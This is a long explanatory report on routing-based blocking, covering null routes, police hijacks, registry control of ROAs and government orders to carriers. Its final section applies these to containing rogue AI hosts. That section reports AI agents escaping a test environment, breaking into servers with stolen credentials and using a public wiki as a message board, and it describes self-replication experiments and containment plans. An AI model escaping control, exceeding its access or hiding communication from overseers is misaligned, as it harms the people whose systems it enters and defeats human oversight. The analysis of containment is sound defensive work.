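The prefix had been offline for six weeks, so the hijack is unlikely to have cut anyone off from a working service. But Aruba announced 256 addresses when ROS needed only one. Packets from anyone still trying to reach another Santrex customer's server in that range could have gone to Aruba, and the published accounts don't cover what happened to that traffic.

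They don't mention a court order for the announcement either. D'Itri, a network operator, wrote that some of his peers appeared to have taken part in what people would usually consider a crime. Apparently nobody noticed the hijack until July 2015, when hackers published Hacking Team's emails. Operators were still arguing about it in 2019, when a subscriber to a RIPE mailing list suggested, with a smiley, that this hijacker could count as a "good actor". Another subscriber replied that neither Hacking Team nor Santrex deserved that description.

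Santrex's network was already down, so the operation did not reduce crime from it. The operation did show that a hijack can capture connections from machines that trust a particular address. Spammers take over idle address blocks in the same way, so other networks have no technical way to tell a police hijack from a criminal one.

### The case for and against

The strongest argument for null routes is speed. Lumen began blocking Kimwolf's servers more than five months before the court-approved seizure. Kimwolf's operators expected to lose servers quickly and kept replacing them, so a warrant for a particular server could easily have been outdated before a judge signed it. Level 3 set up its null routes about two weeks after its first talks with Cisco.

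Carriers can also act when a hosting company won't, as with McColo, or when a court has no power over that company. In early 2026 Google disrupted IPIDEA, a service that sold access to infected home devices. About a month later a rival, G3Proxy, moved its control servers from the United States to Chinese networks, according to Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research arm. A US seizure warrant has little force in China, but a US carrier can still discard its customers' traffic to those servers.

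The main objection is that carriers answer to almost nobody when they block criminal networks. A court has to consider evidence before it orders a hosting company or an address registry to act, but Lumen decides for itself. It said most of the Kimwolf servers it blocked had not been publicly identified as control servers, so outsiders could hardly have checked its choices. It published no estimate of how much innocent traffic was lost. It also sells security products based on the same research, which gives it a reason to advertise its successes. McColo's providers at least acted on evidence gathered by a newspaper, although McColo had no hearing either.

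Critics also point out, correctly, that the effects are short-lived, but the same is true of other methods. IPIDEA was running again within hours of Google's action. It had about 25 per cent fewer infected devices for months, but was larger than ever by early July. Dutch police shut down the botnet behind a similar service, ASOCKS, and nobody has rebuilt it, but the service continued almost without a break by reselling access to other botnets. NSOCKS, which Lumen disrupted in 2024, struggled for about six months before it recovered. Black Lotus Labs concluded that action against a single service or botnet is unlikely to have a lasting effect.

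Coordination may improve the results. Arnold (2026) reported for Spamhaus in *Botnet Spotlight* that some large networks had become better at removing control servers in the second half of 2025, though criminals were still adapting.

How long the effect lasts also depends on how well a botnet's operators have prepared. Six botnets had controllers behind McColo's two transit providers, and many of their infected machines couldn't contact any other host, so disconnecting McColo silenced them for days. Kimwolf's operators had built their botnet to survive the loss of any one server, so Lumen had to keep finding the replacements.

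## Can a government make a foreign address unreachable everywhere?

No government can make a foreign address unreachable everywhere on its own, because no single organisation decides which routes the internet's networks accept. Lumen's null routes against Kimwolf stopped traffic only inside Lumen's own network, and the Carabinieri's hijack worked because nobody else was announcing the addresses. A government that wants to go further has to give orders to the company that hosts the machine, the carriers that bring it traffic, or the regional registry that records who holds the address block. Registries have the widest reach, and route origin validation (ROV) has extended that reach.

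### Orders to hosts and carriers

A government's simplest option is to order the hosting company to unplug the machine, which makes it unreachable from every network without changing any routes. The holder of an address block, or its only transit provider, can make the whole block unreachable by withdrawing its route. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Rostelecom stopped announcing seven prefixes of Russia's e-government site, probably to protect it from floods of traffic.

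A government's blocking orders work only on companies it has power over. Rothenberger, Asoni and colleagues noted in *Internet Kill Switches Demystified* (2017) that national shutdowns had so far been self-inflicted. The governments of Egypt, Libya and Syria, for example, had used state-run providers to cut off their own countries. To cut off a machine abroad, a government needs help from a foreign court or company.

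A government can also turn to domestic carriers, some of which run networks on several continents. If a carrier rejects the target's route, customers with a second provider can still reach the target through that provider. If the carrier keeps passing the route on but discards packets sent to the target, it also cuts off networks that have another path but prefer this one. In both cases, traffic that doesn't cross the carrier's network still arrives.

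The closest thing to a test came in March 2022, when two large US carriers, Cogent and Lumen, reduced their business in Russia. Both presented this as their own decision, though Cogent cited economic sanctions. On 3 March Cogent told its Russian customers that it would end all their services the next day. The mobile operator VEON and the backbone operator Transtelecom lost their Cogent links at 17:05 UTC on 4 March, five minutes after the deadline. Madory (2022), in *Updated: Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia*, called it unprecedented for a backbone carrier to disconnect its customers in such a large country.

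The withdrawal went little further. In an October talk, *Internet impacts due to the war in Ukraine*, Madory (2022) reported that Cogent had reconnected VEON the following week and never disconnected other Russian customers, including Rostelecom. ThousandEyes (2022) compared routing tables from 8 February and 8 March and found that Cogent appeared as Rostelecom's direct provider over 140 per cent more often on the later date. This comparison counts routes, not traffic, but it rules out a disconnection. Lumen stopped selling new services in Russia and ended one contract with a Russian financial institution, which according to Madory had no practical effect on the country's connections.

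Even this limited action affected other countries. VEON and Transtelecom also carry traffic for Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, and Madory expected that cutting off Rostelecom would have affected Iran, Azerbaijan and Belarus.

One carrier's withdrawal, much of which never happened, doesn't show what all the large carriers could do together. But Rostelecom also bought transit from Vodafone, Telecom Italia Sparkle, Lumen and Arelion, which have their headquarters in four different countries. A government that wanted to isolate Rostelecom would have needed cooperation from all four, and from any network that exchanged traffic with it directly.

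### The Dutch police order to RIPE NCC

In 2011 the US tried to give orders to registries in a case about DNSChanger, malware that sent infected computers' name lookups to servers run by criminals. The criminals mainly wanted to redirect searches and earn money from advertising, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at the University of Cambridge. After the authorities broke up the scheme, the non-profit ISC ran replacement DNS servers at the same addresses so that 4 million people would not lose their connections all at once.

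The FBI obtained a US court order to stop anyone else from getting control of those addresses. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Court says RIPE NCC has no standing in Ghostclick case* (2013), the order required all the regional registries to prevent transfers of the blocks and unauthorised changes to their records. ARIN, the North American registry, complied. RIPE NCC is a Dutch association, so the FBI asked the Dutch police for help, and they ordered RIPE NCC to lock the registration of four IPv4 blocks from 8 November 2011 to 22 March 2012 (RIPE NCC, 2011).

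The order was therefore meant to keep the addresses in service. A lock on a registration doesn't affect routing anyway.

The order's legal basis was weak. The police relied on Article 2 of the Dutch Police Act, which describes their duties in general terms. The Internet Governance Project noted that the Dutch Supreme Court had repeatedly struck down orders based on this article and had upheld only those that barely encroached on people's rights. RIPE NCC still obeyed. On a RIPE mailing list, Luck (2011, *NCC acting on registrations pursuant to "police order"?*) asked how this fitted with RIPE NCC's recent assurance that it would not act on registrations, and by extension on certificates and ROAs, without a Dutch court order. RIPE NCC replied that its lawyers thought it would be liable for the consequences if it refused.

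Later legal advice contradicted this, and RIPE NCC unlocked the blocks on 10 January 2012, ten weeks early. In August 2012, Senki's *RIPE NCC Responds to the Rove Digital/DNS Changer Re-allocations* reprinted RIPE NCC's explanation, after people involved in the clean-up were surprised to learn that RIPE NCC was reallocating some of the addresses. One of them, Barry Greene, told Dark Reading in *Some 'Operation Ghost Click' IP Addresses Back From The Dead* that 200,000 to 300,000 computers were still infected. A criminal who obtained the addresses could have taken over those computers, so the FBI had good reason to want the lock, even if the lock's legal basis was poor.

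RIPE NCC sued the Dutch state because the prosecutor had reserved the right to seize its "administration" without explaining what that covered. RIPE NCC argued that Article 2 lets the police make people tolerate a minor restriction, but not order them to act. It also argued that Dutch law does not allow the seizure of data, and that a Dutch court must approve seizures requested by foreign authorities. According to RIPE NCC's summary (2012), the state argued that police and prosecutors could issue such orders at their discretion, and that a civil court might not have jurisdiction over them.

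The court never chose between these positions because it declared the case inadmissible, in a verdict RIPE NCC received on 13 February 2013 (RIPE NCC, 2013). Two Dutch professors who read the verdict for the Internet Governance Project thought the main reason was that RIPE NCC had not shown a "concrete and realistic threat" of seizure. RIPE NCC decided not to appeal, so the case left open whether Dutch police can order a registry to change its records. Police forces kept asking RIPE NCC for help, but *RIPE Publish 2015 Law Enforcement Requests* (Neylon, 2016) reported that none of the eight requests RIPE NCC received in 2015 came with a Dutch court order.

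### Ukraine's requests

On 28 February 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN, which coordinates the top of the domain name system. He asked it to revoke .ru and Russia's other domain endings, help revoke the security certificates of websites under them, and shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg (Fedorov, 2022). He added that he would ask RIPE NCC to withdraw the right of all its Russian members to use their IP addresses.

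ICANN refused Ukraine's request within days. It said it had no authority to impose sanctions, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. The covering message for ICANN's *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (2022) said of the internet that "no one actor can control it or shut it down". That is true of the whole internet, but a single address block is much easier to cut off.

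RIPE NCC's board had already resolved that wars and political disputes should not affect people's means of communication (Kaufmann, 2022, *RIPE NCC Executive Board Resolution on Provision of Critical Services*). On 10 March, RIPE NCC (2022) told Fedorov that it had no mandate to withdraw the addresses and could not do so unilaterally under Dutch law and its members' policies. It also thought that withdrawal was unlikely to affect Russian traffic immediately and would make the registry less useful for identifying where traffic came from.

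RIPE NCC was willing, however, to use its records to protect Ukrainian networks. When Ukraine's internet association wrote, RIPE NCC offered a lock to protect members' addresses from fraudulent requests, but refused to exclude Russians from the discussion of a permanent policy.

The two organisations chose to refuse, and they might have acted differently under a court order. RIPE NCC's technical argument would still have applied, but only if the order was limited to the registration.

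### Deleting a ROA and making a route invalid

A registry can affect routing through the certificates and ROAs that ROV relies on. Kent and Ma (2017), in *Adverse Actions by a Certification Authority (CA) or Repository Manager*, a document from the internet's standards body also known as RFC 8211, examine what happens when someone changes these records against the address holder's wishes. The cause may be a mistake, an attack or a legal order. They describe six ways to do it:

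- deleting a record
- withholding a new one
- corrupting one
- replacing one with an altered version
- revoking the certificate behind it
- inserting an unauthorised one

A registry can do all six to the networks below it. Networks that let the registry run the whole system for them are the most exposed, because it has their signing keys and publishes their records. But even a network that keeps its own keys depends on a certificate that the registry issues and can replace.

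Deleting a ROA usually doesn't make an address unreachable. With no ROA for the prefix, the genuine route changes from valid to "not found", and networks that use ROV normally accept such routes. Revoking the holder's certificate usually has the same result, because other networks then ignore every ROA signed under it. In both cases, the holder loses its protection against hijacks.

The genuine route becomes invalid when a ROA covers its prefix but names a different origin, and no other ROA matches the route. A registry could name AS0 in the new ROA. AS0 is reserved and no network may use it as an origin, so an AS0 ROA can never match a route. Address holders use these ROAs legitimately to state that nobody should announce a block of addresses.

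The table applies the rules to Riverbank Video (AS64496), the invented company that announces 198.51.100.0/24.

| What the registry does | Origins named in the remaining ROAs | Riverbank's route | Networks that drop invalid routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AS64496 | valid | accept it |
| Deletes Riverbank's ROA | none | not found | accept it |
| Adds an AS0 ROA and leaves Riverbank's | AS64496 and AS0 | valid | accept it |
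| Deletes Riverbank's ROA and adds one for AS0 | AS0 | invalid | drop it |
| Deletes Riverbank's ROA when a provider has one for a larger block around it | the provider's AS | invalid | drop it |
| Adds an AS0 ROA when Riverbank has never signed one | AS0 | invalid | drop it |

Networks that don't validate accept the route in all six cases. The last row shows that a company can't protect itself from the registry by refusing to sign its prefix. An unsigned prefix is easier to invalidate because there is no genuine ROA to delete first.

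A registry could also help a government divert the traffic. Suppose the target announces a /22. The registry signs a ROA that lets a police network announce the four /24s inside it, and the police network does so. The new routes pass ROV, and every network that receives them uses them instead of the target's /22, so the hijack could reach almost the whole internet. The target could announce the same /24s, but validating networks would drop its routes unless it had a ROA for them. The hijack would work less well against a target that already announces a /24. There seems to be no public case of a registry doing this under a legal order.

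### How precise would it be?

Cooper, Heilman and colleagues (2013), in *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities*, found that an authority can invalidate a single ROA several levels below it. In their model, the US carrier Sprint had issued a certificate to a smaller company, Continental Broadband, which had signed five ROAs. Revoking the certificate would invalidate all five. To invalidate only the ROA for 63.174.16.0/20, Sprint could replace the certificate with one that left out 63.174.24.0/24. The target ROA would then cover 256 addresses that weren't in the certificate, so other networks would reject it. The other four ROAs didn't cover those addresses and would stay valid.

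This would be hard to notice because, although authorities are supposed to list revoked certificates publicly, they can overwrite or delete a record without listing it, and routine changes look much the same.

Targeting the route is less precise. A ROA for a single address doesn't cover the /24 around it, so it can't make the /24's route invalid. If Riverbank's site shared its /24 with 255 other websites, a registry could cut off all 256 or none. Rothenberger and colleagues suggest measuring the precision of a shutdown as the share of its total impact that falls on the intended target. If all 256 sites had equal traffic, the precision would be about 0.4 per cent. A court that seized the site's domain name would affect only that site.

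A government could have this power over a machine in another country, because registries answer to the courts of their own countries but the addresses they allocate are used across borders. Cooper and colleagues compared address allocations with routing data and found that ARIN, through its certificate for Sprint, could invalidate ROAs for networks in Europe and the Middle East. One block held by the US carrier Level 3 covered networks in Russia, China, France and Japan, among other countries. These results come from a model of a system that then had fewer than 1,400 ROAs, and companies have moved many addresses since, so the examples may be out of date.

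### How far would it reach?

An invalid route disappears only from networks that drop invalid routes and from those that depend on them for transit. Enough networks already fall into these two groups that false records can cause a serious outage, as happened in the 2024 attack on Orange España.

A registry's changes to an address's route origin authorizations (ROAs) probably wouldn't make it unreachable everywhere. Networks that don't check routes against ROAs would still reach the address if they had a direct link to it or a path through other networks that don't check. Operators can also add exceptions to the list of ROAs their routers use. A government that objected to a foreign registry's decision could order its own providers to do this, and the address would stay reachable inside the country.

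Today, revoking a certificate alone would usually leave the route "not found" and working, because hardly any networks use BGPsec, an extension of BGP in which each network signs the path. Rothenberger and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion, that revocation "effectively makes the prefix invisible", but they assumed that every network used BGPsec and that none could fall back on ordinary BGP.

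They estimated that networks could recover from the theft of a registry's key in less than 48 hours, because the registry would issue a new key and other networks would download the corrected records within a day or so. But a registry under a court order can't simply make that repair, so Kent and Ma expect recovery from legal compulsion to be slow, even though the technical change takes effect quickly.

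Some networks could keep dropping the route after the order ended. If a company publishes its ROAs from a server inside the affected block, networks that drop the route can't reach the server to download the corrected ROA. Cooper and colleagues showed that this could turn a brief fault into an outage that lasted until someone fixed it by hand.

### The price of dropping invalid routes

A network can reduce a registry's power over it by using an invalid route only when it has no other route for the same prefix, instead of dropping every invalid route. Cooper and colleagues compared these two policies.

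| Policy | Someone hijacks a smaller block inside the site's prefix | A registry makes the site's own route invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Drop invalid routes | Site stays reachable | Site is lost |
| Use an invalid route if there is no other for the prefix | Hijack succeeds | Site usually stays reachable |

The lenient policy would not have stopped the 2008 YouTube leak, even if YouTube had signed a ROA, because Pakistan Telecom's /24 was the only route for that prefix. The strict policy would have contained the leak, but it also lets a registry use a false ROA to cut off a network. A lenient network isn't fully safe from the registry either, because it may never receive the genuine route if all its neighbours drop that route.

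For most networks the strict policy is still the better choice, because leaked blocks and hijacks keep happening, while registries have so far resisted political requests to withdraw addresses. But this depends on registries continuing to resist. When the Dutch police gave their order in 2011, very few networks had signed ROAs, so changing them would have had little effect. More than half of IPv4 prefixes now have ROAs, so a similar order could do far more damage.

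*From the Consent of the Routed*, by Heilman, Cooper and colleagues, proposed tools that detect and display changes to certificates and ROAs, so that outsiders could notice a takedown. The tools would not restore the route, but they would give the address holder and other operators a chance to challenge the change or add a local exception.

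## What would happen if networks tried to cut off rogue AI hosts?

A rogue AI host is a computer running an AI system that operates outside anyone's control. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked whether the United States could shut down the whole internet to stop a hostile AI from spreading. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposed a scale of responses with network disruption in the middle. Neither paper explains how carriers would block a few known hosts, although a government would probably try that long before trying to shut down the internet.

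### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI models at OpenAI escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, an AI company. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) also reported that OpenAI's agents had separately used a public wiki as a message board. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

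In October, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). In the experiments, models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves to other machines, but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. An AI spreading across cheap devices such as Android TV boxes might need days to double its number of copies, but it would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

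Palisade Research tested agents that hacked vulnerable machines, copied their own parameters onto them and launched working replicas. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said they worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI acting on its own.

Some critics think "rogue" is the wrong word for the July incident. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, in a badly secured test environment. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, called it "spectacularly negligent" to give agents hacking tools and let them run unwatched for days. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, saw the incident as the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching a catastrophically dangerous level. Network operators can mostly ignore this argument, since an attack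 does the same damage whether it comes from a careless test or an AI with its own aims. But the cause affects who can stop the attack, because a negligent company can still switch off its own servers.

People also disagree about where a runaway AI could run. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that today's smart models need massive data centres and that few computers could host them. Zhou and Freeman's results weaken this argument for small models but not for the most capable ones. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the scenario was reasonable to consider, but that nobody yet knew how likely it was.

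The hardware a rogue model needs matters a great deal for routing, because a model that needs a data centre runs on a machine with a known owner and a fairly stable address, while one that fits on a TV box could be in anyone's home.

### A global shutdown through BGP

Vermeer works at RAND, a US research organisation. He considered only catastrophic incidents, and only measures the US might carry out quickly on its own. Besides an internet shutdown, he looked at AI tools to hunt the rogue AI and nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics. By his estimate, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike.

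His main plan for a shutdown depends on the Tier 1 carriers, which can reach the whole internet through free peering with one another. If they all withdrew their routes at once, he wrote, nearly the entire internet would become unreachable. They could prolong the outage by ignoring other networks' withdrawals, as happened by accident in a large outage in 2020. The plan rests on three assumptions:

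1. The US government could take control of all or nearly all Tier 1 carriers at the same time.
2. Stopping these carriers would stop internet traffic, and the AI could not set up fast routes through smaller networks.
3. The carriers could stop routing quickly once the government controlled them.

Vermeer thinks the first condition would be especially hard to meet because most Tier 1 carriers are probably outside the US. If the US government controlled only the American carriers, it might isolate the country from the rest of the world. He also expects monitoring systems to detect the change and trigger automatic repairs.

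Vermeer calls the second assumption possibly unrealistic because a capable AI might find other routes. The assumption is doubtful even if the AI does nothing, because two networks that peer directly don't need a Tier 1 carrier to exchange traffic and would stay connected. Vermeer points out that large content companies have private links and even private undersea cables. He uses this only as an argument against disconnecting exchange points, but it also applies to the BGP plan. Withdrawing the top carriers' routes would probably split the internet into disconnected parts, and the big cloud companies, which have much of the hardware that a large AI model needs, would be among the last to lose contact with each other.

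Vermeer also suggests a shortcut through BGPsec, the path-signing extension. Someone could compromise the root authority that certifies the Tier 1 carriers and revoke the carriers' certificates, so that other networks would reject their routes. This wouldn't work today, because the certificates come from five registries rather than one root authority, and so few networks use BGPsec that revoking the certificates would normally leave the routes working. Vermeer acknowledges that low adoption limits the idea. He cites an unrepresentative 2022 survey of networks in a routing security programme, in which only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested an early version of BGPsec.

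His count of networks, or ASes, is also too high. He writes that making the internet unreachable would probably require about 200,000 ASes to withdraw their prefixes, but gives no source. Hurricane Electric's figures for July 2026, in which 2,229 networks made up 2.54 per cent of the total, imply about 88,000. The error doesn't affect his argument much, because no government could command even 88,000 networks.

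Vermeer thought the DNS root servers might be an easier target than BGP, since nine of their 12 operators have headquarters in the US. But most lookups would keep working from cached records for about a day. He considered physically disconnecting the internet infeasible because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned submarine cables.

He concluded that even if the BGP plan succeeded, it "would contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI". Each copy could keep running on its own machine, and people would have to find and remove the copies without using the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt financial systems, public safety and critical infrastructure.

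This conclusion is convincing, but we can infer little from it about smaller measures, because Vermeer deliberately left out local options such as separating part of a network or cutting the power to a data centre.

### Matching the response to the harm

Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, covers those smaller measures. He divides containment into three classes:

- **Class 0** measures reach no further than a single facility. Isolating one system is an example.
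- **Class 1** measures restrict critical infrastructure, for instance by shutting down a cloud region or disrupting networks.
- **Class 2** measures shut down infrastructure such as power over wide areas, and accept catastrophic harm to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities use a class of measures only when the incident's harm is roughly as large as the harm the measures would do. For a routing block, that second harm depends heavily on whether the route leaks. A block on three servers is a Class 0 measure if it works as intended, but if it leaks a route for a busy cloud company's addresses, it could do Class 1 damage in countries that never agreed to it. An official applying the rule should therefore consider the damage from a leak as well as from the intended block.

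Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, for accidents such as many AI systems reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene. Against a hostile AI, he recommends deliberate steps, each requiring approval from a higher level than the last. BGP would be a poor basis for an automatic circuit-breaker because a false alarm could cause outages abroad before anyone had reviewed it. The YouTube leak reached its full extent in under two minutes.

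Gruetzemacher also separates containment from what he calls threat neutralisation, which means removing the AI itself. A routing block can only help with containment, so if authorities restore the network while the AI survives, they face the same threat as before.

He thinks partial network disruption could be useful even though the AI would probably keep spreading. But he warns that Class 1 measures assume the AI depends on infrastructure that authorities can control, which may not be true if it runs on consumer devices. On the difficulty of a global shutdown, he relies on Vermeer, whose paper he peer-reviewed, so the two works are not independent assessments of it. He also admits that his framework leaves out international coordination, which a government would need if a block spilled abroad.

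### What players did in a simulated crisis

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours. The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

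Players in all four runs wanted to shut down particular systems but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran them. They thought it was worth isolating data centres that might be compromised, whoever was behind the attack. They also wanted plans and diplomatic contacts in place before a crisis, including a private channel to China.

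The exercise is good evidence of what officials would ask for, but it didn't test whether those measures would work, because its designers decided in advance that the AI would spread everywhere. A LessWrong post, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, describes a different exercise in Washington. The players took months to unplug all the servers internationally, but by then a copy was hiding on a few computers, and they lost. That result also depended on the game's assumptions.

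Smith and colleagues found that players' choices depended mainly on who they thought had attacked them. They considered a forceful response if they suspected China, but wanted China's cooperation if they suspected a rogue AI. Foreign governments would face the same uncertainty if a leaked block cut off part of the internet. The false route would carry the blocking network's AS number, so the country trying to contain the AI could look like the attacker.

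### Three rogue machines in one address block

The earlier worked example used three invented companies called Northern Transit, Southern Transit and Lowland Telecom. Suppose that each is in a different country, and add two more:

- Harbour Hosting (AS64498), in Northland, holds 203.0.113.0/24 and rents out servers. It announces the /24 to Northern Transit (AS64500), its only provider, which is also in Northland.
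- Southern Transit (AS64501), in Southland, is a peer of Northern.
- Lowland Telecom (AS64497), in Lowland, buys all its transit from Southern.
- Eastern Net (AS64499), in Eastland, also buys all its transit from Southern.

Lowland's government learns that three of Harbour's servers are running a rogue AI. Their addresses are 203.0.113.20, 203.0.113.77 and 203.0.113.200. The other 253 addresses in the block serve customers who have nothing to do with the AI. The government has no power over Harbour, so it orders Lowland Telecom to block the three machines.

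With a **packet filter**, Lowland Telecom lists the three addresses on its routers and drops every packet to or from them. Its users lose contact with only those machines. The filter can't leak to other networks, and it makes no difference whether Harbour has a ROA. Users abroad are affected only if Lowland Telecom carries their traffic, as Airtel did for Omantel's customers.

Two of the machines have addresses whose last number is below 128, and the third has one above it, so the smallest block containing all three is the /24. An engineer in a hurry might therefore null-route the whole /24. People in Lowland would then lose access to all 256 addresses, of which only three (1.2 per cent) belong to the rogue machines.

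If the route leaks and Southern does not validate routes, Southern uses the false route and Northern keeps its direct one, as in the Riverbank example. People in Southland and Eastland then lose all 256 addresses too, while people in Northland can still reach both the 253 innocent addresses and the AI. If Harbour announced only a larger block, such as a /22, Northern would also use the leaked /24, and Northland would lose the addresses too.

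Harbour can prevent most of this by signing a ROA for its /24 if Southern uses ROV, because Southern then drops the leaked route and the damage stays in Lowland. The ROA doesn't help if only Eastern Net validates routes, because Eastern Net's only provider would still use the false one.

A null route also blocks less than a filter does. It discards packets going to the rogue machines, but normally not packets coming from them. The machines couldn't exchange data with anyone in Lowland, but they could still flood a target there with traffic.

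Lowland Telecom can instead blackhole single addresses by creating three null routes, one for each rogue machine, which spares the other 253 addresses. It can also ask Southern to discard the traffic throughout Southern's network by sending it these /32 routes with the BLACKHOLE label. If Southern complies without checking, Southland and Eastland lose contact with only the three rogue machines.

If Harbour has a ROA and Southern checks the origin of blackhole requests, Southern refuses Lowland Telecom's request, because Lowland has no right to originate Harbour's addresses. This check protects hosting companies from mistaken or malicious requests, but it also blocks justified ones. Southern's staff could still discard the traffic on their own initiative, as Lumen does with botnets' control servers.

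The table assumes that Harbour announces its /24 itself.

| What Lowland Telecom does | ROA for the /24, and ROV at Southern | Countries that lose the 3 rogue machines | Countries that lose the other 253 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters packets for three addresses | Makes no difference | Lowland | None |
| Null-routes the /24 and leaks the route | No | Lowland, Southland, Eastland | Lowland, Southland, Eastland |
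| Null-routes the /24 and leaks the route | Yes | Lowland | Lowland |
| Null-routes three addresses and asks Southern to blackhole them | No | Lowland, Southland, Eastland | None |
| Null-routes three addresses and asks Southern to blackhole them | Yes, including for blackhole requests | Lowland | None |

In all five cases, the AI keeps its connections in Northland and in any other country whose traffic reaches Harbour only through Northern. Lowland's government can protect its own users from the three machines, which could help if the AI were using them to attack Lowland. But only Harbour or Northern can cut the machines off from nearly everyone, and both are under Northland's law.

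The leaked /24 is the worst choice because it does the most damage to bystanders and cuts the AI off from no more countries than a successful request to Southern would. Lowland Telecom should use the packet filter first, then ask Southern to act on the three addresses.

### Why Telegram is an easier target

Telegram has its own address ranges, so Indian providers disrupted few other services when they blocked it. Those ranges are also public, and Telegram can't easily abandon them because hundreds of millions of people need to reach it.

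Rented machines have none of these features. Suppose that a rogue AI runs on 300 servers, each in a different hosting company's /24. Null-routing all 300 /24s would also cut off 76,500 other addresses. Blocking single addresses would avoid this, but someone would first have to find all 300 machines and then keep the list up to date. Hosting companies give old addresses to new customers, so a block that was correct last week might now cut off an unrelated business.

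Household devices would be even harder to cut off. Their addresses often change, and some providers put many homes behind a single address, so blocking even one address could disconnect a group of neighbours.

Lumen's action against the Kimwolf botnet targeted control servers, so it offers little guidance here. If every device ran its own copy of an AI, as Zhou and Freeman describe, there might be no control server to block. Zhou and Freeman say only that the AI would take days to double its numbers. If it took three days, for example, and nothing slowed it down, 1,000 infected devices would become about a million in a month. Carriers could not keep up with growth near that speed by blocking addresses one at a time.

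Routing blocks are therefore most useful against a large model running on a few powerful machines. Those machines are also the most likely to belong to a company that can turn them off.

### When the host cooperates

If Harbour Hosting agrees to help, no network needs to change its routes. Harbour can disconnect the three machines without affecting the other 253 addresses, and preserve the machines' disks. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to capture and analyse copies of the AI. A null route would not give them a copy to study, because the machine would keep running in someone else's data centre.

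Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, told Ortutay that an AI running on outside hardware would have "no one to turn you off". He reasoned that either the AI would be paying for the service or the people paying would not know it was there. This would be a serious problem for the company that developed the AI, but the AI would still be a customer of whoever owned the hardware, and a hosting company can disconnect a customer even if it pays on time. The hosting company would first have to know that something was wrong, so finding the machines quickly would help more than a faster way to block them.

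Routing action becomes worth considering when a host refuses to help, as McColo did for years, when nobody can reach its staff in time, or when the AI has taken over the systems the host uses to manage its servers. Even then, the host's transit provider is the best place to act. Northern could discard traffic for the three addresses, cutting them off from almost everyone outside Harbour's network. A packet filter in Lowland could reduce the danger there while Lowland's government tried to persuade Northland's.

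### Who could order a block, and who could undo one?

Lowland's government can order a block only within its own territory. A law like the one India used against Telegram might cover a rogue AI host, but it wouldn't give Lowland any authority over Southern, Northern or Harbour. Northland's courts or police might have authority over Northern and Harbour. No international body can order a network to accept or withdraw a route.

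The same is true when a block spills. Lowland Telecom can end the leak by withdrawing its route, or Southern can end it by rejecting that route. Southland's regulator might be able to order Southern to do so. Harbour, whose customers are losing service, can do little except phone people, as YouTube did in 2008, and it is less well known than YouTube. It can't win back much traffic by announcing smaller address blocks, because it is already announcing a /24.

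A rogue AI would make it harder to reverse a leak quickly. Gruetzemacher wants authorities to keep measures against a hostile AI in place until they have verified that the threat is over. That makes sense for the block inside Lowland, but an engineer might apply the same rule to the leaked route and refuse to withdraw it. Complaints from abroad might not help, because the engineer could mistake them for objections to the block itself, as may have happened at Rcom.

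The government could reduce this risk by writing the order to specify the three addresses, require a method that creates no BGP route, and name an official who can lift the block at any hour. The order could also tell Lowland Telecom to withdraw any leaked route at once without asking for permission. Otherwise Southern might respond as PCCW did in 2008, by withdrawing every prefix its customer originated. Because Southern is Lowland Telecom's only provider, that would cut much of Lowland off from the rest of the world during an emergency.
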